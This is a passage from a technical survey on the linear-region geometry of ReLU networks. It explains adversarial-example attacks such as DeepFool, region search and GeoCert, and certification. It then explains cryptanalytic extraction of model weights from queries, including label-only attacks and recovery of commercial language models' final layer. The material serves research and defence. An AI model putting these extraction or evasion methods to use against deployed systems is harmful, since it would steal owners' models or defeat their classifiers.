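These results refute the idea that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. They also show that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the gradient further along the line between them. But as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, the linear explanation doesn't require the two to share a region. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves plotted class scores along an attack direction and called them "conspicuously piecewise linear".

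The argument about many small changes adding up requires only that the score keep falling along the attack. This can happen even if the gradient changes sharply, because the slope along a line changes little when the line crosses a border at a shallow angle. For example, when a line in the direction (1, 0.9) crosses the diagonal x1 = x2 in the example network, the gradient jumps from (−1, −1) to (−2, 0). That change is as large as the original gradient, but the slope along the line only goes from −1.9 to −2. The 250% figure compares whole gradients, so it may overstate how much the slope along the attack changes.

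Two proofs also support a weaker form of the explanation, but only for networks with random weights, not trained ones. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the result in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that adversarial examples also exist in deeper networks. The gradient can change abruptly at each border between regions, but the function stays close to linear over the distance needed to reach an adversarial example, and it is closer to linear in wider networks.

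*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a newer explanation of adversarial examples, based on superposition. In its toy classifiers, attacks exploited the overlap between feature directions. This is compatible with the linear explanation because it describes where the harmful directions come from.

### DeepFool: one linear step at a time

The fast gradient sign method uses a fixed ε, so it doesn't look for the smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced a method that does. It treats the network as its local affine map and moves straight to the nearest point where that map gives zero. If g is the gradient, the step is

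−f(x)·g/‖g‖²,

and its length is |f(x)|/‖g‖. If the network's answer hasn't changed, DeepFool computes a new gradient and steps again. With several classes, it computes the distance to each wrong class and steps towards the nearest. At the end it lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses the decision boundary.

From (0.2, 0.6), the step has length 1.7/√2, or about 1.20, and leads to (1.05, 1.45). This point is still in the starting region, so f is exactly zero there and one step is enough.

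There is a nearer such point, though. The region's border is only 0.28 away, and a different formula applies beyond it. In the region on the right, where f = 2.5 − 2x1, the decision boundary is the line x1 = 1.25. The nearest point on that line is (1.25, 0.6), at a distance of 1.05.

If the decision boundary is closer than the region's border, no other region can contain a closer adversarial example, so the step is the smallest possible. At (1.1, 0), for example, the boundary is 0.15 away and the border 0.78. If the border is closer, its distance is still a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At (0.2, 0.6), this bound is only 0.28, while the true distance is 1.05. Croce and colleagues use the smaller of the two distances as a quick robustness certificate, as do Singla and Feizi.

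On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison favours DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel and used the same ε for all images. DeepFool's main advantage over the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues was speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took about one second, compared with more than 50 for the optimisation method, and found changes of 2.3% rather than 2.4%.

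DeepFool can also fail completely. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off, f is 2.5 and the gradient is zero. DeepFool's step formula then divides by zero, and any attack that only follows the gradient stays where it is. Yet the decision boundary is only 1.75 away, at (1.25, 0). *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports vanishingly small gradients in trained networks, in regions far from the decision boundary, and recommends a different kind of attack there.

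### Searching nearby regions

Within one activation region, finding the nearest adversarial example is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The attacker minimises the squared distance to the original input, subject to the region's inequalities and the condition that a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. In the example network, the solution for the region on the right is (1.25, 0.6).

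The hard part is choosing the regions. It might seem natural to solve one region and then move to its neighbour, but in many dimensions the solution usually lies where several faces meet, and the number of regions around such a point can be exponential. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, choose regions at random instead:

1. They run DeepFool and move its result back along the line to the original input until it lies on the decision boundary.
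2. They solve the quadratic program in the region around the original input.
3. They pick random points near several of the best adversarial examples so far, and solve the program in each point's region.
4. They do the same in a smaller neighbourhood of the single best example, and then repeat steps 3 and 4 with smaller distances.

When the search starts from DeepFool's point (1.05, 1.45), a random point such as (1.2, 0.9) is enough for it to find the region on the right and the true minimum. The search also doesn't need a slope. For the input (−0.5, 0), any point in the region on the right leads it to (1.25, 0).

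On two small digit classifiers, Croce and Hein could compare their method's results with the smallest possible adversarial change, computed by a mixed-integer solver. Their method found this minimum for all 50 test images. The attack by Carlini and Wagner, then considered the best, uses gradient descent to reduce both the size of the change and the correct class's lead. Its changes were on average 3% and 7% larger than the minimum for the two networks, and about 45% larger in the worst cases.

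The main experiments used 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 hidden neurons. Croce and Hein count their method as better than the Carlini-Wagner attack on 17 of them. On 16, their method needed smaller changes to the images on average, by up to 9%. On the 17th, the averages were nearly equal, but the Carlini-Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 12.2% of the images. Either method could be much better on individual images. In one case, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change only 27% as large as theirs, so a random search of a limited number of regions can miss a much closer boundary.

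These networks were all fully connected. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the search to large networks and compared it with the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves back inside the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The networks' accuracy under the region search was similar to or significantly lower than under the established attacks, so those attacks had made some networks look more robust than they were.

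### GeoCert: expanding until the answer is certain

A random search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a closer one may lie in a region it didn't visit. GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), removes this uncertainty by visiting regions in order of distance. It keeps a list of region faces and pieces of the decision boundary, sorted by distance from the input, and repeatedly takes the nearest item. If the item is a face, GeoCert opens the region behind it and adds that region's faces and pieces of decision boundary to the list. If the item is a piece of decision boundary, GeoCert stops, because everything else on the list is at least as far away.

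From (0.2, 0.6), the list starts with two diagonals and the decision boundary that DeepFool found at 1.20. The search then goes as follows:

| Nearest item | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal between the upper and right quarters | 0.28 | Opens the right quarter, with a decision boundary at 1.05 |
| Diagonal between the upper and left quarters | 0.57 | Opens the left quarter, which has no decision boundary |
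| Diagonals around the lower quarter | 0.63 | Opens the lower quarter, with a decision boundary at 2.13 |
| Decision boundary x1 = 1.25 | 1.05 | Stops |

At each stage, the distance in the table is a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a user who runs out of time still gets a guarantee.

GeoCert can also use an upper limit on the length of the network's gradient, which is 2 in the example. Since f is 1.7 at the start, GeoCert can compute that the boundary is at least 1.7/2 = 0.85 away before it opens any other region. If it sorts the faces by distance plus f/2, it opens only the right quarter before it stops. It skips the left and lower quarters because f is still too high at their borders.

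Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with 40 and 70 hidden neurons that separate the digits 1 and 7. A mixed-integer solver found the same exact distances faster. For the Euclidean distance on the 40-neuron network, it took 5.8 seconds and GeoCert took 21.9. In one comparison, GeoCert's changes were on average 31.6% smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Croce and Hein measured much smaller gaps of 3% and 7% on their own small networks, so how close that attack comes to the minimum depends heavily on the network, and perhaps on the attack's settings.

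With a slightly larger network and a five-minute limit, neither exact method finished, so exact distances remained limited to very small networks. GeoCert's lower bounds were higher than the solver's in every case. For one image, GeoCert proved a lower bound of 2.25 and the solver 2.0. But Jordan and colleagues tested the solver only at distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have proved 2.25.

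### Training for larger regions

If regions are small, the certificate from a single region is weak. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that pushes both region borders and decision boundaries away from the training points:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here d_B is the distance to the nearest border of the region, d_D is the distance to the decision boundary of the local affine map, and γ_B and γ_D are the target distances. d_D is negative if x is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. With both targets set to 1, the point (0.2, 0.6) has a penalty of 0.72, all from the region border 0.28 away. In practice, the method starts by pushing away many of the nearest borders at once and reduces the number as training continues.

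On one fully connected network for traffic signs, training with the penalty made it possible to prove the smallest adversarial change for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, using only the region around each image. With ordinary training, this was possible for about 1%. The penalty also slightly lowered test error, from 12.3% to 11.2%. But the single-region proof worked for almost no images on any of the convolutional networks, with or without the penalty.

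The minimum changes computed for the traffic-sign network also made it possible to test attacks on a large set of images. For 18.5% of the images, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a change at least 10% larger than the minimum, and in the worst case its change was more than three times the minimum.

For convolutional networks, the main benefit was that other verifiers could check them, because moving region borders away from the data leaves fewer unstable neurons. On a digit classifier trained normally, a mixed-integer solver certified 1% of 1,000 images in almost 2,000 minutes. With the penalty, it certified over 99% in 35 to 79 minutes. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, combining the penalty with adversarial training raised the test error from 25% to 35%. The solver and another verifier together could still guarantee correct answers for only about 46% of images when each colour value could change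 by 2/255.

A linear function is vulnerable to adversarial examples only if it is steep compared with the margin between the classes. This training also increases the margin, so larger linear regions can help even if linearity causes adversarial examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks given other kinds of robust training also had fewer linear pieces along a line, up to five times fewer. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is a side effect.

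### Confidence far from the data

The outermost regions extend to infinity, and a linear formula can keep growing there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this growth can push a classifier's confidence towards 1. If we multiply an input by a growing factor k, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the class scores and the differences between them change in proportion to k, so softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives one class a probability that approaches 1.

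In the example network, multiplying (0.2, 0.6) by k gives f = 2.5 − 0.8k. If f is class A's score and class B's score is always 0, the probability of class B is 1/(1 + eᶠ). This is 99.6% at k = 10 and over 99.999% at k = 20, however far these points are from any training example.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region. The example network breaks this condition in its left quarter, where f is constant and the probability of class A therefore stays at 92% along the whole ray through (−1, 0). Hein and colleagues argue that trained networks will hardly ever have such regions.

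Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the problem still occurs. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to their maxout network, it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases. A radial basis function network never did this. Its outputs depend on the distance to stored points and fade to zero far from all of them.

Rescaling the probabilities afterwards can't fix this, because a large enough k overcomes any fixed scale. Hein and colleagues instead fill half of each training batch with noise images and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. Training on noise alone still left high-confidence points close to the noise images, so the method also searches around each image for the point with the highest confidence and trains on that point. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images,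 with similar test error.

### Standard attacks in 2025 and 2026

The standard test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein from 2020 that needs no manual settings. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the benchmark RobustBench uses it as its standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main attacks:

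- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They use different measures of how close the network is to an error.
- FAB looks for the smallest change by repeatedly projecting onto a linearised decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack tries random changes and looks only at the network's outputs, so a zero gradient doesn't stop it.

For example, if an attacker can change each coordinate of (−0.5, 0) by up to 2, two of the four corners of the allowed square are in class B, and random trials soon find one.

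None of the four attacks computes activation regions. FAB comes closest because it uses the local affine map, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits it on the grounds that it is much less effective than the others. The older methods are still used mainly for Euclidean distances, where the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) runs DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An obvious reason to avoid regions is the extra computation. A gradient takes one backward pass, while searching a region means solving a quadratic program with an inequality for every hidden neuron that might switch.

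An attack can exploit near-linearity without computing the exact linear pieces. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) assumes that a network is almost linear at medium distances and uses this to choose which wrong classes to try first. It then runs only a version of PGD. On ImageNet, this attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more, in a fifth of the time.

These attacks work on transformers and other networks with smooth activations because they need only a gradient, or no gradient at all. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for robustly trained ImageNet classifiers, measured on 1,000 images with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value:

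| Network | Type | Accuracy on clean images | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | Convolutional, ReLU | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional, GELU | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 73.4% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

PGD alone overstates the accuracy of all four networks, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

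If the example network uses GELU instead of ReLU, the gradient at (−0.5, 0) is about (−0.27, 0) instead of zero. DeepFool's first step then goes in the right direction, but it overshoots to about x1 = 10, and the attacker has to search back along the line for the boundary. GELU also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and at (−1, 0) its slope has the opposite sign. A gradient attack from there moves left, away from the boundary, so it still needs random restarts. GeoCert can't be used on the GELU network, because the network has no flat faces to put on GeoCert's list.

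## Recovering a network's weights from its kinks

An attacker who can't see a ReLU network's weights can still choose inputs and read the outputs. Wherever the slope of the output jumps, a neuron is switching on or off, and the attacker can use the jump to work out that neuron's weights. Researchers call this model extraction, and they judge an attack by how many queries it needs, where each query is one input sent to the network.

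Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat extraction as a form of code-breaking. ReLU networks and block ciphers both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs to uncover a secret, either the network's weights or the cipher's key.

### Two kinks, two neurons

Fix x2 at 0.6 in the example network, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and let x1 vary:

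| x1 | Slope in x1 | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| From −0.6 to 0.6 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Above 0.6 | −2 | (−2, 0) |

The attacker can estimate a slope from the outputs at two nearby points. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a kink in between, and the attacker can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. The attacker then estimates the gradient on each side of the kink by slightly changing each input coordinate there.

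The gradient changes by −(1, 1) at the first kink and by −(1, −1) at the second. These are the weights of z1 and z2, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight of −1. The other neuron contributes the same gradient on both sides of the kink, so it cancels. The kink's position gives the bias. The pre-activation of z1 is zero at (−0.6, 0.6), and −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, so z1 has no bias.

### What the jump leaves open

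An attacker can't resolve two ambiguities in the weights from the network's outputs, but doesn't need to, because neither affects the function. The two neurons can be swapped, along with their output weights. A neuron's incoming weights and bias can also be doubled if its outgoing weight is halved, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z).

The attacker still needs the sign of the weights, because a jump of −(1, 1) also fits a neuron with weights (−1, −1) that switches off at the kink instead of on. To find the sign, the attacker can start at (−0.6, 0.6) and move by (0.5, 0.5), which raises z1 by 1 and leaves z2 unchanged. The output falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Moving by (−0.5, −0.5) instead leaves the output at 2.5, so the neuron is off on that side and its weights point in the direction (1, 1).

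Some networks have further ambiguities. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, describe two connected neurons that are never on together. The weight between them never affects the output, so its exact value can't be recovered from the network's outputs.

### Why deeper layers are harder

Rolnick and Körding prove that, in almost every network whose activation regions all have different formulas, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. A boundary that never bends therefore belongs to a neuron in the first layer. For later layers, one can calculate the weights from the bends.

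The enlarged example network, with its third neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), shows how. Suppose the attacker knows the first layer and wants the third neuron's weights, a1 and a2. In the right quarter both earlier neurons are on, so the boundary is perpendicular to

a1(1, 1) + a2(1, −1) = (a1 + a2, a1 − a2).

The attacker finds that the boundary is vertical there, so a1 − a2 is zero and the two weights are equal. The boundary also passes through (0.5, 0.5), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the bias is −a1. This gives h1 + h2 − 1, up to scale and sign.

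In the upper quarter h2 is zero, so a kink there gives no information about a2. In a large network, about half of the previous layer's neurons are off at a typical kink, so each kink gives only a partial list of weights. The attacker has to work out which kinks belong to the same neuron and which come from other layers, then merge the partial lists for each neuron.

Errors also grow from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They added a refinement step that roughly doubles the number of correct bits before the attack moves to the next layer.

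Finding the signs is harder too, because the attacker can no longer change one neuron's value without changing the others in its layer. In general, Carlini and colleagues had to try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for a layer of n neurons.

### The first results

Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Carlini and colleagues reached deeper networks with far fewer queries. In the table, 80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output:

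| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Extracting the largest network, a digit classifier, took less than an hour, but it has only one hidden layer, and the deeper networks are tiny. In slides about the work, Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker can extract the parameters under certain conditions, including a small, fully connected ReLU network with few layers, 64-bit arithmetic, and fully precise inputs and outputs.

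### Finding the signs in polynomial time

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) tests each neuron's sign separately instead of searching over sign combinations. Starting at one of the neuron's kinks, the attacker moves the input slightly in each of two opposite directions, chosen to change this neuron's pre-activation a lot and the others' only a little. ReLU blocks the change on the side where the neuron is off, so the output usually changes more on the other side. The effects of other neurons can hide this difference at a single kink, so the attack takes a vote over 200 kinks.

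They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Trying every combination of signs would have meant 2²⁵⁶ cases per layer, but the attack found all the signs in about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. In the five middle layers, where the attack relied on this test, the first vote got 3 of 1,280 signs wrong, and the procedure had marked all three as uncertain. Algebraic methods handled the other layers.

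The running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons instead of exponentially. But *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment assumed the attacker already knew every weight up to sign. In practice, nobody had an efficient way to recover weights up to sign beyond the third hidden layer.

Liu and colleagues traced this to two problems. The equations for a deep layer often contained too little information to determine its weights, and the attack could treat kinks from later layers as kinks in the layer it was recovering. They gathered equations from more regions and filtered out the kinks from later layers. Their attack then ran from start to finish on two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. It took about 300 million queries and under two hours for a digit classifier, and about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours for a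 CIFAR-10 network. With 16 neurons per layer, it stopped at the seventh layer.

The attack recovered at least 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output in the two smaller networks. This figure overstates how well it did on deeper layers, because more than 90% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In several deeper layers, the attack missed around a tenth of the weights. The missed weights had an effect in about a quarter of the input space. More queries can recover some of them, but not those whose kinks all lie where the preceding neuron is off.

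### When the attacker sees only the label

Many services return a class without its score, so the attacker can't measure slopes. The attacker can still detect neurons from the decision boundary, which bends wherever it crosses a neuron's boundary. In the example network, the decision boundary runs along x1 + x2 = 2.5, turns at (1.25, 1.25), on the diagonal where z2 switches, and continues along x1 = 1.25.

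With two inputs, each bend is a point, so two bends on the same straight boundary determine the neuron's line. This method wouldn't work on the example network, which has only one bend per neuron. With more inputs, each bend is a flat set with two fewer dimensions than the input space, and the attacker combines several bends to find the neuron's hyperplane.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues built an attack based on this idea, using only the network's output labels. It found every sign correctly in a CIFAR-10 network, but the program already had the kinks and boundary directions when the sign test began.

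In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that hard-label extraction is polynomial. The attack needs to see each neuron switch. In 20-layer networks trained on small pictures of digits or clothing, they found neurons whose chance of switching shrank exponentially with depth, so an attacker might need exponentially many queries to see one switch. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, but missing one that is always on distorts the estimates for the next layer, and collecting more bends doesn't remove the error.

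Their evidence comes from measurements on particular networks, not a proof about all networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-on neurons in their trained eight-layer network. Still, the newer measurements undermine the assumption that a reasonable number of queries will reveal every neuron.

Ito and colleagues also offer a way to handle neurons that are always on. Such a neuron outputs w·x + b, so a neuron in the next layer that gives it weight a receives a(w·x + b), which is affine. The attacker can recover the combined effect from bends in the next layer without seeing the first neuron switch. The copy is then accurate on inputs that keep that neuron on.

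In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) then carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies chose the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real pictures. They tested the sign-recovery step separately on larger networks. In a network with 128 neurons per layer, it got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, using data the attack had already collected.

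*Normal Alignment* (2026) reports exact sign recovery in polynomial time from labels alone. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) gives faster ways to group bends by neuron, a step it identifies as requiring a lot of computation. It also notes that label-only attacks now work on convolutional networks with average pooling, but not yet on those with max-pooling.

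### Extraction without kinks

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues wrote that piecewise linearity was the only assumption their attack could not do without. Smooth networks can also be attacked, but with a different method. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other activations that become almost linear outside a narrow zone. The method uses higher derivatives and compares neighbouring zones where the network is nearly linear.

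If the example network used GELU, its gradient along the line x2 = 6 would be almost exactly (0, 0) at x1 = −12, (−1, −1) at 0 and (−2, 0) at 12. The differences between successive gradients are again −(1, 1) and −(1, −1), although the gradient changes gradually.

The sign ambiguity also carries over to GELU. GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals z, just as for ReLU, so flipping the sign of a neuron's input weights and bias changes the function only by a linear term. But GELU(2z) isn't 2·GELU(z), so the scale of the weights isn't arbitrary as it is with ReLU. Asselineau and colleagues report that, for several activations, the weights are easier to recover up to sign than with ReLU.

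Curvature offers another way in. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measure the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. For one output of a network with a single hidden layer, it is

H(x) = Σ vⱼ·σ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)·wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ are neuron j's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. Each neuron contributes a multiple of wⱼwⱼᵀ, which is the same for wⱼ and −wⱼ. For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so this measurement would find nothing.

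A single Hessian may not be enough to identify the neurons' directions. In the GELU version of the example network, the Hessian at (0, 0) is about −1.6 times the identity matrix, which any two perpendicular directions of equal weight would produce. At (1, 1) the two neurons contribute different amounts, which distinguishes the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) from other perpendicular pairs. Different outputs also mix the same neurons in different proportions, so Hasan and Vassilev look for one set of directions that fits many Hessians at once.

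They tested this on feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, in small image classifiers. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered its neurons' directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. This is much less precise than the kink-based results, since 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. Even so, when they built a replacement block from these directions and fitted its remaining parameters, the classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the block's outputs or adding noise weakened the attack, but choosing a better step size restored most of its accuracy.

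### Transformers and language models

Hasan and Vassilev's attack requires direct access to the inputs and outputs of one block, which an ordinary service doesn't provide. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also attacks a block on its own. In a GLU block, each unit multiplies an activated number, σ(g·x), by a second linear one, u·x. For GELU or SiLU, adding the unit's outputs at x and −x gives

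σ(g·x)(u·x) − σ(−g·x)(u·x) = (g·x)(u·x).

Reversing the sign of g reverses the sign of this sum, so the sum contains information about g's sign, but the difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on it.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) still uses activation boundaries, because the block's feed-forward part contains ReLUs. Earlier attacks find kinks by taking tiny steps, which is unreliable when outputs have limited precision. The new attack samples outputs on both sides of the boundaries and fits a ReLU network with more neurons than the target. It then uses the boundaries in that network as a starting point for fitting a network of the target's size.

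Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed language models as an open case because their inputs are discrete. An attacker can replace one word with another but can't make arbitrarily small changes to the input.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial language models without using kinks or small input changes. That layer multiplies a list of hidden numbers by a matrix to produce a score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. There are far more scores than hidden numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

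For example, if a model has two hidden numbers, h1 and h2, and its three scores are h1, h2 and h1 + h2, then every list of scores lies in the same plane. An attacker who collects enough lists learns that there are two hidden numbers and can recover the final matrix up to an invertible mixing of them. This works whatever activation functions the earlier layers use, but it doesn't reveal those layers' weights.

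## What GELU, SwiGLU, softmax and normalisation do to the linear pieces

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token on its own. If x is one token's list, the usual arrangement is

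u = x + Attention(Norm(x)) and y = u + FeedForward(Norm(u)),

where Norm rescales a list to a standard size. Adding x back in does no harm to linear pieces, because if a block computes Ax + c in some region, the sum is (A + I)x + c, where I is the identity matrix. The activation functions, the attention and the normalisation each break the pieces in a different way.

### GELU and Swish

GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) are

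GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) and Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both functions multiply z by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas ReLU's factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

GELU and Swish are close to ReLU and never exceed it. The largest gap is 0.17 for GELU, at z = ±0.75, and 0.28 for Swish, at about z = ±1.28. At z = 3 the gap is 0.004 for GELU but still 0.14 for Swish. Swish can be sharpened by increasing η in z·sigmoid(ηz). The largest gap is then 0.28/η, so the function converges to ReLU as η grows. Large pre-activations have the same effect as a large η, so a GELU network whose neurons mostly receive values like 10 or −10 is almost piecewise linear.

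The slopes don't converge in the same way. Swish has a slope of ½ at zero however sharp it is. Its curvature there is η/2, so in a sharper Swish the slope changes by the same amount over a narrower interval. GELU's slope also goes outside the range from 0 to 1, falling to −0.13 at z = −1.41 and rising to 1.13 at z = 1.41.

In the example network, replacing ReLU with GELU gives f = 2.5 − GELU(x1 + x2) − GELU(x1 − x2):

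| Input | f with ReLU | f with GELU | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1.7 | 2.01 | (−1, −1) | (−1.22, −0.82) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.82 | (−2, 0) | (−2.17, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | None (on a border) | (−1.59, −0.59) |
| (−1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.82 | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0) |

On the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1, the minimum of f with GELU is about 0.55, at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), compared with 0.5 along the whole right-hand edge with ReLU. The network still answers class A throughout the square, and here the ReLU proof is enough to show it. GELU is never larger than ReLU and both output weights are −1, so switching to GELU can't lower f and raises it by at most 2 × 0.17 = 0.34. In a deep network with thousands of neurons, the differences between GELU and ReLU can add up and later weights can magnify them, so the ReLU proof soon stops being enough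 and a verifier has to bound the curved functions directly.

No region of the GELU network has a constant gradient, because GELU's second derivative is zero only at z = ±1.41. The gradient at (0.2, 0.6) still approximates f well nearby. It predicts that raising x1 by 0.1 lowers f to 1.886, and the true value is 1.880. But the prediction is exact only at the point itself, so there is no region of exact predictions for a set of inequalities to describe.

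### Regions by probability

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, rescue part of the region picture by assigning an input to regions with probabilities. ReLU picks the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. Suppose a neuron instead gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to its value. The "on" option then has probability

e^z/(e^z + e^0) = sigmoid(z),

and the average output is z·sigmoid(z), which is Swish. The same change turns max-pooling into a softmax-weighted average.

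These probabilities come from a statistical model in which each input belongs to one of several Gaussian clusters, one per affine piece. A ReLU neuron selects the most likely cluster, while a Swish neuron uses the probabilities of both, which preserves information about how close the input is to the border between them.

A single parameter β connects the two. The probabilities maximise β times the average value plus (1 − β) times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. This gives a Swish with sharpness η = β/(1 − β). At β = 1 it is ReLU, and at β = ½ it is the ordinary Swish. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, so the output is the linear function z/2.

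The Swish version of the example network gives these probabilities at (0.2, 0.6):

| Activation pattern | Probability | Value of its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 28% | 2.1 |
| Only z1 on | 41% | 1.7 |
| Only z2 on | 12% | 2.9 |
| Both off | 19% | 2.5 |

The average is 2.11, exactly the Swish network's output. Each pattern's probability is the product of one factor per neuron, which Balestriero and Baraniuk justify when the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. The pattern that ReLU would choose has a probability of 41%, so (0.2, 0.6) does not clearly belong to one region. At (2, 6), where the pre-activations are ten times larger, the same pattern has a probability of 98%.

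Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections depend on each input having one formula, but under this account an input has several. A linear program can still find the smallest value of one region's formula, but that doesn't bound the network's output, because the other formulas also contribute to it. With more than one hidden layer, averaging the final outputs of all the patterns no longer gives the network's exact output, because the later neurons apply a nonlinear function to values that have already been averaged.

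Balestriero and Baraniuk trained convolutional networks with a penalty that pushed the filters towards being perpendicular, and accuracy rose in all nine combinations of dataset and learning rate, for example from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. This is evidence that perpendicular filters improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether trained networks should be interpreted in terms of soft regions. GELU also falls outside their derivation, although Φ(z) is a probability too, the chance that z plus standard normal noise is positive.

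### Gated and squared units

Few current language models use plain GELU or Swish. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the standard feed-forward block of a Llama-style model, called SwiGLU:

FeedForward(x) = W_down[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

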